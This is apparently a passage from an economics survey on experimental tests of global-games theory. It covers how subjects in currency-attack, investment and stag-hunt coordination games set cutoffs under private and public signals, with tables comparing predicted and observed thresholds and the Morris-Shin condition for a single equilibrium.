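The students never stated a cutoff, so Heinemann and colleagues had to infer it from the students' choices. *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2002), an earlier version of the study with 25 sessions and 345 students, describes the method in detail.

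The experimenters first checked whether students used cutoffs. A student's ten choices in a round fit a threshold strategy if the highest number at which the student chose A is below the lowest number at which the student chose B. Among students new to the game, about 92 percent of these sets fit a threshold strategy and included no dominated action. Random clicking would produce a threshold pattern only about 1 percent of the time, since only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns qualify. On average, about 11 of the 15 students passed the test in the first round and nearly 13 in the second. In the last four rounds, at least 13 passed in every session.

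This is weaker support for the theory than it may seem. A higher Y makes B more profitable and easier to achieve, so a cutoff is the best reply to almost any guess about what the others will do, and people can arrive at one without many rounds of iterated elimination. When Y is public, there are also equilibria without a cutoff, such as one in which everyone chooses B between 40 and 50 but A between 50 and 60. Yet the share of threshold strategies was about the same in both kinds of session. Heinemann and colleagues think people used cutoffs because they were unsure what the others would do.

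To estimate where the cutoffs lay, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the choices from the last four rounds at each value of T. The curve gives the probability that a student who sees the number x chooses B:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(a − bx)).

Half of the students choose B at x = a/b, which estimates the average cutoff. The curve is steeper when b is larger. If all the students switch at nearly the same point, b is large and the estimated standard deviation of the cutoffs, π/(b√3), is small.

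In one Frankfurt session with private signals and T = 20, the curve fitted to the 600 choices had a = 5.43 and b = 0.117, which implies an average cutoff of 46.4 with a standard deviation of 15.5. On this curve, 13 percent of students choose B at a signal of 30 and 83 percent at a signal of 60, so people in the same group behaved very differently. In a session with Y announced, T = 50 and Z = 100, the average cutoff was 53.3, with a standard deviation of only 1.6.

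The researchers also looked at when B actually paid. For each half of a session, they found the highest state up to which B always failed and the lowest state from which it always succeeded. The midpoint between these is the group's success threshold. In one session with Y announced, B always failed up to 54.67 and always succeeded from 56.26, so the threshold was about 55.5. This threshold can differ from the average cutoff. If B needs only six people, for example, a few very cautious students raise the average cutoff without affecting when the group succeeds.

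Experimenters can also ask subjects for their cutoffs instead of inferring them from choices. Duffy and Ochs (2012), in *Equilibrium selection in static and dynamic entry games*, ran a version of the game in which they announced Y to groups of 10. In half of the games, subjects chose A or B after seeing Y. In the other half, they named a cutoff before the computer drew Y, and the computer then chose for them. With T = 20, the average cutoff across six sessions was about 30 when subjects chose directly and 31 when they named a cutoff. With T = 50, the averages across four sessions were 52 and 55. All four averages are well below the predictions, which Duffy and Ochs put at 42 for T = 20 and 62 for T = 50, so inferring cutoffs from choices does not explain the gap.

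Duffy and Ochs also reshuffled the groups after every game, so that a group couldn't as easily work towards a better outcome over time. In other sessions, subjects could switch to B at any point over ten rounds and could see how many others had already done so. Choosing B early can then encourage others to follow, and in the efficient equilibrium everyone chooses B whenever Y is above T. But the average cutoffs were about the same as when everyone had to choose at the same time.

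### Predictions and behaviour

The table compares the predictions with the results that Heinemann and colleagues report for students new to the game. Most of the evidence comes from the sessions with Z = 60, because only two sessions of each kind used Z = 100.

| | Z = 60, T = 20 | Z = 60, T = 50 | Z = 100, T = 20 | Z = 100, T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient cutoff | 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| **Private signals** | | | | |
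| Predicted cutoff | 41.8 | 66.0 | 32.4 | 61.0 |
| Average cutoff | 42.0 | 57.0 | 29.8 | 55.2 |
| Success threshold | 44.2 | 54.7 | 29.4 | 52.8 |
| **Y announced** | | | | |
| Predicted cutoff (small noise) | 44.0 | 64.0 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| Average cutoff | 37.8 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 53.0 |
| Success threshold | 40.5 | 52.8 | 26.6 | 51.6 |

The cutoffs moved in the predicted direction when the payoffs changed. With private signals and Z = 60, increasing T from 20 to 50 raised the average cutoff by 15, compared with a predicted 24. Lowering Z from 100 to 60, which means that B needs more people, raised the average cutoff by 12 when T was 20 (predicted 9) and by 2 when T was 50 (predicted 5). In the currency model, this means that higher trading costs and tighter capital controls both made successful attacks rarer, as Heinemann's correction to the 1998 model implies.

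This pattern rules out two simple explanations. If groups always reached the efficient equilibrium, the cutoff would equal T and would not depend on Z. If people chose B only when they needed nobody else, the cutoff would be 76 or 73.3, depending on Z, and would not depend on T. But Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance predicts the same direction of changes as the theory of global games.

For private signals with T = 20 and Z = 60, the average cutoff was 42.0, very close to the theory's prediction of 41.8. The success threshold of 44.2 also fits the theory, since B would succeed more often than not from Y = 44 upwards if all 15 students used a cutoff of 41.8.

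This accuracy is partly luck, however. The average cutoff at T = 20 was 44.4 in the five sessions that began with that value, and 39.5 in the five that began with T = 50 and changed to 20 later. In theory, the order should not matter. Many students reported in a questionnaire that they chose B whenever their number was above T by some margin, such as 10 or 20, which they adjusted with experience. With T = 50, groups learned that a small margin was enough, and they may have kept that margin when T fell to 20.

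At T = 50, behaviour was much closer to the efficient equilibrium than the theory predicts. With private signals and Z = 60, the average cutoff was 57.0 instead of the predicted 66.0. Groups succeeded once Y reached about 55, whereas they would have succeeded only from about 62 if everyone had used the predicted cutoff. With Y announced, the average cutoff was 52.6, close to the efficient cutoff of 50.

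Heinemann and colleagues suggest that the number of people needed may explain why groups came closer to efficiency at T = 50. Just above Y = 50, B needs eight of the 15 people, so a group can still reach an efficient outcome if several players are cautious. Just above Y = 20, B needs all 15. No group in the study settled on a cutoff that required more than 12 people.

With private signals, many students at T = 50 took more risk than was in their own interest. A student with a signal of 57 would think Y was equally likely to be anywhere from 47 to 67. Groups succeeded when Y was about 54.7 or higher, so B would pay with a probability of about 0.62, and would pay about 61 on average when it did. Its expected payoff was therefore about 37, much less than the safe 50. Given what the others did, choosing B only with a signal above about 61 would have been better. But at T = 20, a student with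 a signal of 42 could expect about 19 from B, almost the same as the safe 20.

More practice did not remove the gap. In two control sessions, students with private signals played 40 rounds at T = 50, and their average cutoffs were 60.4 and 56.0. Heinemann reports no convergence to the equilibrium, although it is the only outcome that survives iterated elimination. He attributes this to the students all profiting from the deviation, even though each could have done better by being more careful.

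Higher stakes seem to have made people more cautious. In two other control sessions, one situation from each half paid one euro per point, so the safe action was worth 20 or 50 euros. In the session with private signals, the average cutoff was above 55 at T = 20, far higher than the predicted 41.8, and above 62 at T = 50. In the session with Y announced, the averages were about 47 and 57. Heinemann attributes the difference to risk aversion. The evidence comes from only two sessions, but it suggests that the close match at T = 20 may depend on the small sums that experimenters usually pay.

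For the sessions with Y announced, statistical tests rejected the efficient equilibrium, the global-game selection and risk dominance as exact predictions. A simpler rule fitted better, in which each student assumes that each of the others will independently choose B with probability ⅔, and plays the best reply. With Z = 60, the best reply is a cutoff of 40 when T is 20 and 52 when T is 50. But Heinemann and colleagues chose ⅔ because it fitted the data best, and they acknowledge that this was not a fair test of the rule.

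### What announcing the state changed

If noise in private signals rules out all but one equilibrium, removing the noise should bring the others back. Outcomes could then depend on self-fulfilling beliefs, and groups facing the same payoffs could settle on very different cutoffs. Some economists had concluded that public information might make financial markets less stable.

The experiment showed little evidence of this. With Y announced, T = 20 and Z = 60, any cutoff between 20 and 76 could be an equilibrium, but the success thresholds of the nine groups of new students all lay between 33 and 48. Their standard deviation was 4.5, compared with 4.0 among the ten groups with private signals. At T = 50, the standard deviations were 2.2 with Y announced and 2.8 with private signals.

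Within a group, outcomes were somewhat easier to predict when Y was public. In 24 of 26 cases, a single value of Y separated all of B's failures from all of its successes. With private signals, this was true in only 9 of 24. Most of this difference comes from random errors in the signals. If many students happen to see signals that are too high, B can succeed at a value of Y where it would normally fail.

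The frequency of mistakes supports the same explanation. On average, students with private signals would have changed about one choice in ten after seeing the result. Even if they had all used the same cutoff, the random signals would have caused 0.6 to 0.7 such mistakes per ten choices. When Y was public, mistakes became rarer with practice, apart from a temporary rise when T changed.

Announcing Y had a small effect on the cutoffs that the theory does not predict. It lowered the success threshold by about 2.5 and the average cutoff by about 4, which brought groups closer to the efficient equilibrium. In this design, the lower threshold made a successful attack about 3 percentage points more likely. If everyone used the predicted cutoffs with Z = 60, B would begin to succeed at about 44 in both conditions when T is 20. When T is 50, it would begin to succeed at about 62 with private signals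 and at 64 when Y is announced. Announcing Y should therefore have made no difference when T is 20 and made attacks slightly rarer when T is 50.

Heinemann and colleagues attribute the effect to the amount of uncertainty people face. A student with a private signal is unsure about both Y and the other students, and may compensate by choosing B only at a higher signal, where B needs fewer people. If this is right, more precise signals should also lead people to take more risks. Later experimenters tested this by varying the precision.

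The similarity between the two conditions makes the theory's predictions more widely useful, but it is a problem for the theory's explanation. Noise in the signals cannot explain why groups without noise settled on similar cutoffs. In both conditions, people may be unsure what others will do, and this may matter more than what they know about Y. Alternatively, people may perceive even an announced number imprecisely, so that some private noise always remains.

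### Pairs of players and five states

In *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games* (2007), Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter tested a game in which iterated elimination takes only four steps. Two players choose between A and B. A pays X whatever the other player does, while B pays 80 if both players choose it and 0 otherwise. X is 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 with equal probability. Each player receives one of five private hints about X, numbered here from 1 to 5. For each value of X, the possible hints are equally likely.

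The last two columns of the table show how the elimination works. At each step, the player assumes that a partner will choose A if the partner's hint has already ruled out B, and B otherwise.

| Hint | Possible values of X | Expected payoff from A | Most that B can yield | Step that rules out B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 90 | 86 | 80 | 1 |
| 2 | 70, 80, 90 | 81.4 | 80 | 1 |
| 3 | 60, 70, 80 | 70 | 53.3 | 2 |
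| 4 | 50, 60, 70 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 3 |
| 5 | 50, 60 | 54 | 34.7 | 4 |

A player with hint 3, for example, knows there is a ⅓ chance that the partner has hint 1 or 2 and will choose A. B then yields at most 80 × ⅔ = 53.3, less than the 70 expected from A. After four steps, the only remaining strategy is to choose A at every hint. If X is public, "both choose B" is also an equilibrium when X is between 50 and 80, and below 80 it pays both players more than "both choose A".

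The subjects played 50 rounds in groups of eight, with a new random partner each time. Four groups received private hints and six learned X itself. In the first five rounds, the two conditions did not differ significantly at the lowest hint or value. The groups with hints then moved gradually towards A over about 30 rounds. In the final rounds, they chose B only 12 percent of the time even at hint 5, where B is most tempting. The groups that knew X did not converge on A on average, and over the whole session they chose B 62 percent of the time when X was 50.

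The subjects' final behaviour matches the theory, but they do not seem to have reasoned through the four steps to reach it, and their written comments gave no sign that they had. Cabrales and colleagues conclude that people learned to avoid B after choosing it and receiving nothing. Subjects quickly stopped choosing B at hints 1 and 2, where a player can rule it out without considering the partner, and did so more slowly at the lower hints.

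The result is hard to interpret because the theory predicts A, which is also the safer choice. A guarantees X, while B can leave a player with nothing, so someone who ignored the partner's information and only wanted a certain payoff would choose A every time. A is risk-dominant at every value of X in the experiment, since B yields only 40 on average against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. The theory therefore predicts no switch between actions within the range that the subjects saw.

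In an earlier working paper with the same title, Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2002) were already cautious about this. They ran 15-round sessions in which X was always 50 and everyone knew it. Subjects chose B 49 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for subjects with hint 5 in the first 15 rounds of the sessions with private hints. Cabrales and his coauthors wrote that it was unclear whether private information or risk dominance was responsible for the results, and that if it was risk dominance, the complicated model of private signals might be unnecessary.

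A second version of the game, in which A paid more when the partner chose B, shows how much the result depends on the payoffs. In the state where B was most attractive, A now paid 20 if the partner also chose A and 68 if the partner chose B, while the payoffs from B were unchanged. In both versions, a player in that state should choose A if the partner chooses A with a probability above 37.5 percent, but the gain from choosing correctly was 40 percent as large in the second version. Iterated elimination still leaves only A at every hint.

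This time, only four of the eight groups with private hints converged to A at the lowest hint. Two converged to B, and in the other two, subjects chose B 60 and 66 percent of the time. Cabrales and colleagues see this as evidence for learning, because people learn more slowly when mistakes reduce their earnings less. But the new payoffs also made the efficient outcome more attractive. In the state where B was most attractive, two players who both chose A now earned 20 each instead of 50, while two who both chose B still earned 80 each. The experiment can't separate the effect of this change from the effect of weaker incentives.

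The game with 15 players avoids the main ambiguity of the two-player game, because its safest strategy and its predicted strategy are far apart. With Z = 60, the safest strategy was to choose B only when Y was at least 76, the point from which B was certain to succeed. In the 25 sessions that Heinemann and colleagues reported in 2002, no group's success threshold was above 59.

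## Do people move toward the risk-dominant choice as signals become more precise?

The theory's central prediction is that people move toward the risk-dominant choice as the noise in private signals shrinks. Heinemann and colleagues compared only one level of noise with a treatment in which everyone knew the state, so their experiment could not show a trend. Later experimenters gave some groups more precise signals than others.

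### An investment game with four levels of noise

Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, had students at New York University play an investment game in pairs for 50 rounds. A safe action always paid 0. A risky action cost 18 and paid the state, θ, if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. It succeeded if both players chose it and θ was above 0, or if θ was at least 100, whatever the partner chose. At θ = 50, players who both took the risky action earned 32 each, while a player who took it alone lost 18.

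In each round, the computer drew θ from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. Each player then saw θ plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation, σ, of 1, 10 or 20, depending on the session. In a fourth set of sessions, both players saw θ itself. The 144 subjects kept the same partner throughout. After every round they learned θ, how many of the pair had taken the risk, and what they had earned.

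If both players know θ, both actions are equilibria at every θ between 18 and 100. The efficient cutoff is 18, because above it both players gain if both take the risk. The risky action returns θ/2 on average against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action, so it is risk-dominant when θ is above 36.

### Why the predicted cutoff rises with precision

The theory predicts that more precise private signals make people more cautious. The predicted cutoff rises from 18.7 when σ is 20 to 28.3 when σ is 10 and 35.3 when σ is 1, and it approaches 36 as σ approaches 0.

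This is partly because the prior mean of 50 is high compared with the cost of 18. A player who sees a signal of 18.7 when σ is 20 expects θ to be about 23, and thinks the partner's signal has a 0.56 probability of being above 18.7.

Noise also makes the risky action more likely to succeed when it is worth more. The action succeeds if the partner's signal is above 18.7, and in that case θ is probably high too, averaging about 32. If the partner's signal is lower, the action fails, but θ is then probably low, so there was less to gain. With a 0.56 chance of success, the risky action returns about 0.56 × 32 ≈ 18 on average, which just covers its cost.

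Both advantages almost disappear when σ is 1. A player who sees 35.3 is nearly certain of θ whatever the partner does, and thinks the partner is about equally likely to have a higher or a lower signal. The risky action then returns about half of θ on average, so θ has to be close to 36 to cover the cost.

### What the subjects did

About 93 percent of the subjects with private signals used a threshold strategy or came very close to one. Szkup and Trevino estimated each of these subjects' thresholds as the midpoint between the highest signal at which they played safe and the lowest at which they took the risk. The table shows the average thresholds for the last 25 rounds. The final column comes from later sessions in which subjects also stated their beliefs.

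| Noise, σ | Predicted cutoff | Average cutoff | Average cutoff when subjects stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Several equilibria | 21.1 | – |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.4 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.4 | 29.4 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 36.2 | 39.9 |

When subjects knew θ, more than 77 percent of them used the efficient cutoff of 18. With σ = 1, the average cutoff was 27.4, well below the prediction. With σ = 10 and σ = 20, the averages were well above the prediction and did not differ significantly from the risk-dominant cutoff of 36. In the main sessions, people therefore moved away from the risk-dominant cutoff and towards the efficient one as their signals became more precise.

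The evidence for this reversal comes mainly from comparing very precise signals with the other two kinds. The averages for σ = 10 and σ = 20 did not differ significantly. A second estimate for σ = 20, from a logistic curve, falls from 36 to 31 if it includes the subjects who did not use a cutoff.

With precise signals (σ = 1), the estimated logistic cutoff also rose during the session, from about 20 in the first 25 rounds to 28 in the last 25. This moved it closer to the theory's prediction, although the first figure is rough because early choices varied so much. Szkup and Trevino stress that the overall pattern was present from the start.

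### Optimism and pessimism about the partner

To find out why the cutoffs moved the wrong way, Szkup and Trevino ran sessions with 58 more subjects. Each subject saw the signal, guessed θ, chose an action, and then stated the probability that the partner had taken the risk. Subjects earned money for accurate answers.

The subjects judged θ well. With σ = 1, their guesses were off by 1.2 on average. With σ = 10, they put an average weight of 0.97 on their signal and the rest on the prior mean, close to the Bayesian weight of 0.96 on the signal. They clearly relied too much on the signal only with σ = 20, when they gave it a weight of 0.93 instead of 0.86.

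Their beliefs about the partner were further from the theory. They thought the partner was more likely to take the risk than the equilibrium cutoff implies when σ = 1, and less likely when σ = 20. When σ = 10, both their beliefs and their average cutoff were closer to equilibrium.

Szkup and Trevino call these departures sentiments and add them to the theory as a number α (alpha) for each player. A player with sentiment α thinks the partner treats a signal as if it were ασ higher than it is. If both players have the same α, the cutoff approaches

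18 / Φ(α/√2)

as the noise shrinks. The denominator is the probability that a player at the cutoff gives to the partner taking the risk. If α is 0, this probability is ½ and the cutoff is 36. If α is 1, it is 0.76 and the cutoff is 23.7. As α grows, the cutoff falls towards 18. The mechanism resembles Yildiz's example of players who each think that the other's signal is probably higher.

A small misjudgement can have a large effect. To explain the average cutoff of 27.4 with σ = 1, α must be about 0.5, which means each player thinks the partner reads θ as half a point higher than the signal shows. This lowers the cutoff by about 8 points, because when signals are this precise, half a point greatly changes a player's guess about whose signal is higher.

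### How well the explanation holds up

The sentiments model can fit any cutoff above 18 if α can change with the noise, so the cutoffs alone don't test it. The stated beliefs are a better test. They make it unlikely that people with precise signals took more risks because they overestimated θ, and they show that expectations about the partner changed with the noise in the direction the model requires.

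But the stated beliefs were also close to what partners actually did, even among subjects with precise signals, who were optimistic compared with the equilibrium. If everyone takes the risk at a signal of 30, a subject can reasonably expect their partner to do so. The beliefs can therefore explain why a low cutoff persists once a pair has adopted it, but not why pairs with precise signals adopted low cutoffs in the first place. Szkup and Trevino take no position on where sentiments come from, though they note that people also tend to be overconfident in easy tasks and underconfident in hard ones.

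The belief data are also too coarse to show what subjects believed at the cutoff. A player who sees 27.4 with σ = 1 should take the risk only if the partner is at least about 65 percent likely to do so. If both players use 27.4 as their cutoff, the true probability that the partner takes the risk, given that signal, is about 50 percent. In the theory, this gap pushes the cutoff up. But the gap exists only within a few points of the cutoff, and Szkup and Trevino averaged beliefs over ranges of ten points. Subjects also had little chance to learn about the gap from experience, because with this prior θ falls within two points of 27.4 only about 3 percent of the time, or once or twice in 50 rounds.

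Attitudes to risk do not explain the pattern well. Risk aversion raises the cutoff at every level of noise, so subjects would have to be risk-averse when their signals were noisy and risk-seeking when their signals were precise. Explaining the cutoffs when θ was public would require much stronger risk-seeking than researchers usually find. Random mistakes don't explain the pattern either. A model in which players sometimes choose the worse action can produce the observed cutoff for σ = 1, but only if choices are much more erratic than the subjects' choices were. It never produces cutoffs as high as those observed for σ = 10 and σ = 20.

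### Partners, priors and a second laboratory

Playing with the same partner for 50 rounds could have helped people reach the efficient outcome, as it did in the effort game of 1990. Szkup and Trevino therefore ran a session with σ = 1 in which subjects changed partners randomly every round, and found similarly efficient cutoffs. Lasting partnerships therefore probably don't explain the low cutoffs with precise signals. They did not repeat this check with public θ, so fixed partners may have contributed to the efficient play in those sessions.

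The size of the predicted rise depends heavily on the prior. Szkup and Trevino calculated that if players ignored the prior and relied only on their signals, the predicted cutoffs would be 24.7 for σ = 20, 30.4 for σ = 10 and 35.4 for σ = 1. These still rise with precision, so neglecting the prior cannot explain why the observed cutoffs fell. But if the experimenters had drawn θ from a distribution with a mean of 0 instead of 50, the same equilibrium condition would give cutoffs of about 35.2, 34.4 and 35.7, with almost no trend.

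The cutoff of 36 for σ = 20 looks far too high only because the prior mean is 50, and a subject who paid little attention to the prior would be closer to the theory. The cutoff of 27 for σ = 1 is harder to explain this way, because the prior has almost no influence on the prediction when signals are so precise.

In *Information quality and regime change*, Helland, Iachan and colleagues ran a separate experiment in Norway with larger groups, of ten players, and a different kind of prior. They used the payoffs of Heinemann and colleagues' currency game, with a safe payoff of 20. The computer drew the state from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely, so only players with signals near the ends of the range had reason to adjust them towards the middle. Signals were wrong by up to 10 in eight of the groups and by up to 20 in the other eight. The theory predicts a cutoff of 41.4 with the more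 precise signals and 37.8 with the less precise ones.

In the first round, the average cutoffs were 37.1 with the better signals and 42.8 with the worse ones, again the opposite of the predicted direction. The evidence is modest because there were only 16 groups. A one-sided test of whether better signals lowered the cutoff gave a p-value of 0.08, although a two-sided test rejected the predicted difference at 0.03. The gap also narrowed over the eight rounds. Helland and colleagues explain the reversal by limited reasoning instead of sentiments. Still, the effect had the same direction with another prior, larger groups and different students.

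### Stag hunts with changing payoffs

Changing payoffs may also lead people to make the efficient choice, whether or not they see the payoffs with noise. The evidence goes back to an experiment that Frederick Rankin, John Van Huyck and Raymond Battalio published in 2000. Their subjects played 75 similar stag hunts in fixed groups of eight and saw the payoffs exactly. The payoffs and the position of the two equilibria in the payoff table changed from game to game.

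Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) explain in *Coordination and Transfer* that researchers at the time believed people who repeatedly play one fixed stag hunt tend to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium. Rankin and his coauthors found that if a group settled on a convention at all, it was the efficient one. Their subjects could not simply repeat an action that had worked before, because its position and payoff changed, so they had to rely on a general feature of the games, such as which equilibrium paid more. Cooper and Van Huyck repeated the stag hunts with new subjects and got the same result.

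As in a global game, the payoffs in this design vary at random around those of a stag hunt. The main difference is that players see them exactly instead of through private noise. Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2018) compared the two cases in *When less information is good enough*. Subjects played in groups of eight, and each chose between a safe action that paid Q and a risky one. The risky action paid the average over the other seven members, counting 500 for each who also took the risk and 100 for each who did not. Q changed in each of the 100 rounds, ranging from about 0 to 600, so each action was dominant in some rounds. Some groups saw Q itself, while in others each subject saw a private signal of it.

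Here a higher Q makes the safe action more attractive, so people take the risk below their cutoff, and a higher cutoff is more efficient. The efficient cutoff is 500. A player who expects half of the others to take the risk earns 300 on average from taking it, so risk dominance and the global-game selection both switch from the risky to the safe action at Q = 300. Small changes in the noise don't change this prediction, because Q affects only the safe payoff. The design thus avoids the effect that made the predicted cutoff vary so much with σ in the investment game.

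Under both kinds of information, behaviour approached the efficient outcome. Leaving aside two subjects with erratic choices, individual cutoffs ranged from 289 to 511 with private signals and from 344 to 504 with public ones, with standard deviations of 51 and 38. When subjects described their strategies, 19 percent said they took the risk whenever Q was below 500, which was the most common exact answer. Someone who follows this rule at Q = 480 needs at least 95 percent of the others to take the risk too.

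Groups settled on different cutoffs. In one, all eight subjects took the risk in the last 25 rounds whenever Q was 486 or less and played safe whenever it was 502 or more. Another group that saw Q switched at about 400. From the subjects' comments, Van Huyck and colleagues concluded that early choices caused the differences. In the groups with the lowest cutoffs, many people had begun cautiously, and those who had hoped for more then lowered their own cutoffs. In the theory, private noise leaves only one possible outcome, so early choices should not have mattered in the groups with private signals.

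Van Huyck and colleagues caution that their result may come more from the "idiosyncrasies of our complete information framework" than from a general tendency to choose the efficient equilibrium. Some features of the design probably made the risky action easier to choose. Because subjects earned their average payoff across seven matches, one cautious person lowered a risk-taker's payoff by only 57 points out of 500, whereas in the currency game one person holding back could reduce the payoff to nothing. Subjects also stayed in the same group for 100 rounds and saw after each round how many people had taken the risk.

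A bet between Cooper and Van Huyck shows how much the type of game matters. Van Huyck thought that groups who had learned to play the efficient equilibrium in the changing stag hunts would also play it in the 1990 effort game, where the lowest effort determines everyone's payoff. Cooper bet $5 that they would not. They tested two groups of eight. Both reached the efficient equilibrium in the stag hunts, but their effort then fell quickly to the minimum in the effort game.

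Cooper and Van Huyck later used more forgiving games, in which a player tried to match, for example, the third-lowest or the median choice of the others. In these games, experience with the stag hunts did raise people's choices, especially in groups that had reached the efficient equilibrium. People can therefore carry a habit of efficient play into an unfamiliar game, as long as a few cautious players cannot ruin the outcome for everyone.

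### When people choose their own precision

Outside the laboratory, people often choose how much information to gather. In *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino had 104 subjects play their investment game with signals they had to buy. The least precise signal (σ = 20) cost 1 token and the most precise (σ = 1) cost 6, with four levels in between. In equilibrium, both players buy a signal with σ = 10 for 2 tokens and use a cutoff of 28.3.

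In the last 25 rounds, 35 percent of purchases were at the equilibrium precision level, 24 percent were of the two most precise signals, and 19 percent were of the cheapest signal. Most subjects kept to one level, which the average subject bought in 22 of those 25 rounds. The table shows the cutoffs of pairs in which both players settled on similar signals. Subjects chose an action after seeing their signal in one set of sessions and named a cutoff beforehand in the other.

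| Noise of the signals bought | Predicted cutoff | Average when choosing an action | Average when naming a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 35.3 or 33.9 | 17.9 | 20.3 |
| 6 or 10 | 31.6 or 28.3 | 26.4 | 34.3 |
| 16 or 20 | 22.8 or 18.7 | 58.5 | 31.3 |

When subjects chose actions directly, the reversal was much stronger than when the experimenters assigned the signals. Szkup and Trevino attribute this to self-selection, in which people inclined to take the risk pay for a precise signal so that they can judge more accurately when to take it, while people who intend to play safe spend as little as possible. About a fifth of those who preferred the cheapest signal never took the risk.

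The early rounds support this interpretation. Even in the first ten rounds, subjects stayed in the same broad category of precision from one to the next about 80 percent of the time. They looked at their partner's past purchases only about a quarter of the time, so they do not seem to have chosen their signals mainly in response to the partner.

If people select themselves in this way, the differences between the rows do not measure the effect of precision, because each row also contains a different kind of person. The high cutoff for noisy signals is also less reliable than the low cutoff for precise ones. Only 5 of the 52 pairs settled on the noisiest signals, and when subjects named their cutoffs beforehand, these pairs had a slightly lower average than pairs with medium precision. The low cutoffs for precise signals appear in both columns and when experimenters assign the signals.

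Before the cost of information, pairs who bought precise signals earned 96 percent of what they could have earned by always taking the risk when it was profitable for both. They would have earned 93 percent if they had used the equilibrium cutoffs. After paying for their signals, they kept 76 percent, slightly less than the 78 percent kept by pairs who bought medium precision. Pairs who bought the noisiest signals kept only 45 percent.

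Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, examined whether people buy too much information because they are unsure what others will do. They used a different game, in which a player names a number and loses points for its distance from θ and, in the strategic version, from the partner's number. This game has only one equilibrium even when θ is common knowledge, so it doesn't test equilibrium selection. But without the partner it is an ordinary guessing task, so comparing the two versions can isolate the effect of strategic uncertainty.

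In the main sessions, everyone saw a very precise public signal and also bought a private one. Because the public signal was so precise, the best choice was the cheapest private signal, at 1 point. This was the most common purchase, but many subjects paid 6 points for a far more precise signal. After the first ten rounds, they did so about equally often with and without a partner. Subjects who bought the 6-point signal ended up with about 105 points instead of 110.

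Subjects weighted the signals differently when they had a partner. In the guessing task, they combined the two signals roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. In the strategic version, those who had bought the more precise signal and expected their partner to have the cheapest one gave their own signal a weight of about 0.40, compared with 0.15 in equilibrium. They relied too little on the public signal, which their partner could also see. This mistake cost them almost nothing, so they had little reason to correct it.

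Subjects still made the mistake when their partner was a computer that played optimally, so doubts about the partner's rationality are not the main cause. The mistake was much smaller when subjects were given the best estimate of their partner's signal. As in the investment game, people were better at judging the state than at judging how another person would interpret it. The 2025 experiment does not explain why precise signals should make people more optimistic about a partner's willingness to take a risk.

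## Does public information bring the other equilibria back?

Besides their private information, traders read central bank announcements, published forecasts and market prices, and they know that other traders read them too. If these public signals are precise enough compared with the private ones, players can coordinate on them, and the investment game has several equilibria again.

### The condition for a single equilibrium

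Morris and Shin add a public signal to the investment game. Everyone sees y, which equals θ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation τ. Each player also sees a private signal x, whose error has standard deviation σ. The prior is flat, as before. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so the public signal has precision α = 1/τ² and each private signal has precision β = 1/σ².

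A player's best estimate of θ is an average of the two signals, weighted by their precision:

(αy + βx) / (α + β).

Suppose both players invest when their estimate is above a cutoff κ (kappa). A player whose estimate is exactly κ must have seen the private signal

x = κ + (α/β)(κ − y).

This player expects the partner's private signal to be κ on average, with variance 1/(α + β) + 1/β. The first term is the remaining uncertainty about θ, and the second is the partner's own error. The partner stays out if their private signal is below the same x, which has probability

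Φ(√γ × (κ − y)), where γ = α²(α + β) / (β(α + 2β)).

Investing yields κ minus this probability on average. A player at the cutoff must be indifferent, so

κ = Φ(√γ × (κ − y)).

The left side has a slope of 1 in κ. The slope of the right side is at most √γ/√(2π), because the standard normal density peaks at 1/√(2π). If γ is at most 2π, or about 6.28, the two sides are therefore equal at only one value of κ, whatever the public signal is. Morris and Shin show that only the strategy with this cutoff then survives iterated elimination. If γ is above 2π, there are three solutions when y is ½ or close enough to it.

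Suppose the public signal has an error of 0.2, so that α = 25. If the private signals have an error of 0.05, β is 400 and γ is 0.8, well below the line. If the private signals also have an error of 0.2, β is 25 and γ is 16.7, well above it. The table gives the cutoffs for a player's estimate of θ in both cases.

| Public signal y | Private error 0.05 | Private error 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.998 |
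| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.992 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.027, 0.50 or 0.973 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.008 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.002 |

With the less precise private signals, several equilibria exist when y is between about 0.404 and 0.596. If y is 0.5, players invest at almost any positive estimate in one equilibrium, and only at estimates close to 1 or higher in another. A third equilibrium, with a cutoff of 0.50, is unstable because if one player lowers their cutoff slightly, the other's best reply is to lower theirs by more. Outside this range there is only one equilibrium, but the public signal almost completely determines what players do.

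The difference comes from what players believe about each other. If the private error is 0.2, a player whose estimate is 0.3 when y is 0.5 has seen a private signal of 0.1 and expects the partner's signal to be around 0.3. There is then a 79 percent probability that the partner's estimate is higher. Investing at 0.3 requires only 70 percent confidence that the partner will invest, so players can support a cutoff even lower than 0.3. If the private error is 0.05, the probability that the partner's estimate is higher falls to 57 percent, below the required 70, and players cannot support such a low cutoff. In Morris and Shin's later terms, a precise public signal moves rank beliefs away from ½.

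Several equilibria can exist even when private signals are more precise than the public one. If the public error is 0.05 and the private error is 0.02, the private signals are more than six times as precise, but γ is 34 and several equilibria are possible. When β is much larger than α, γ is roughly α²/(2β), so if the precision of the public signal doubles, private precision must roughly quadruple to keep γ the same.

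### Why public news has such a strong effect

Public news can have a disproportionate effect even when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose the public error is 0.2, the private error is 0.05, and the public signal y rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A player who cared only about θ would treat the rise as weak evidence and lower the private signal at which they would invest by about 0.006. In the investment game, that threshold falls by about 0.065, roughly ten times as much.

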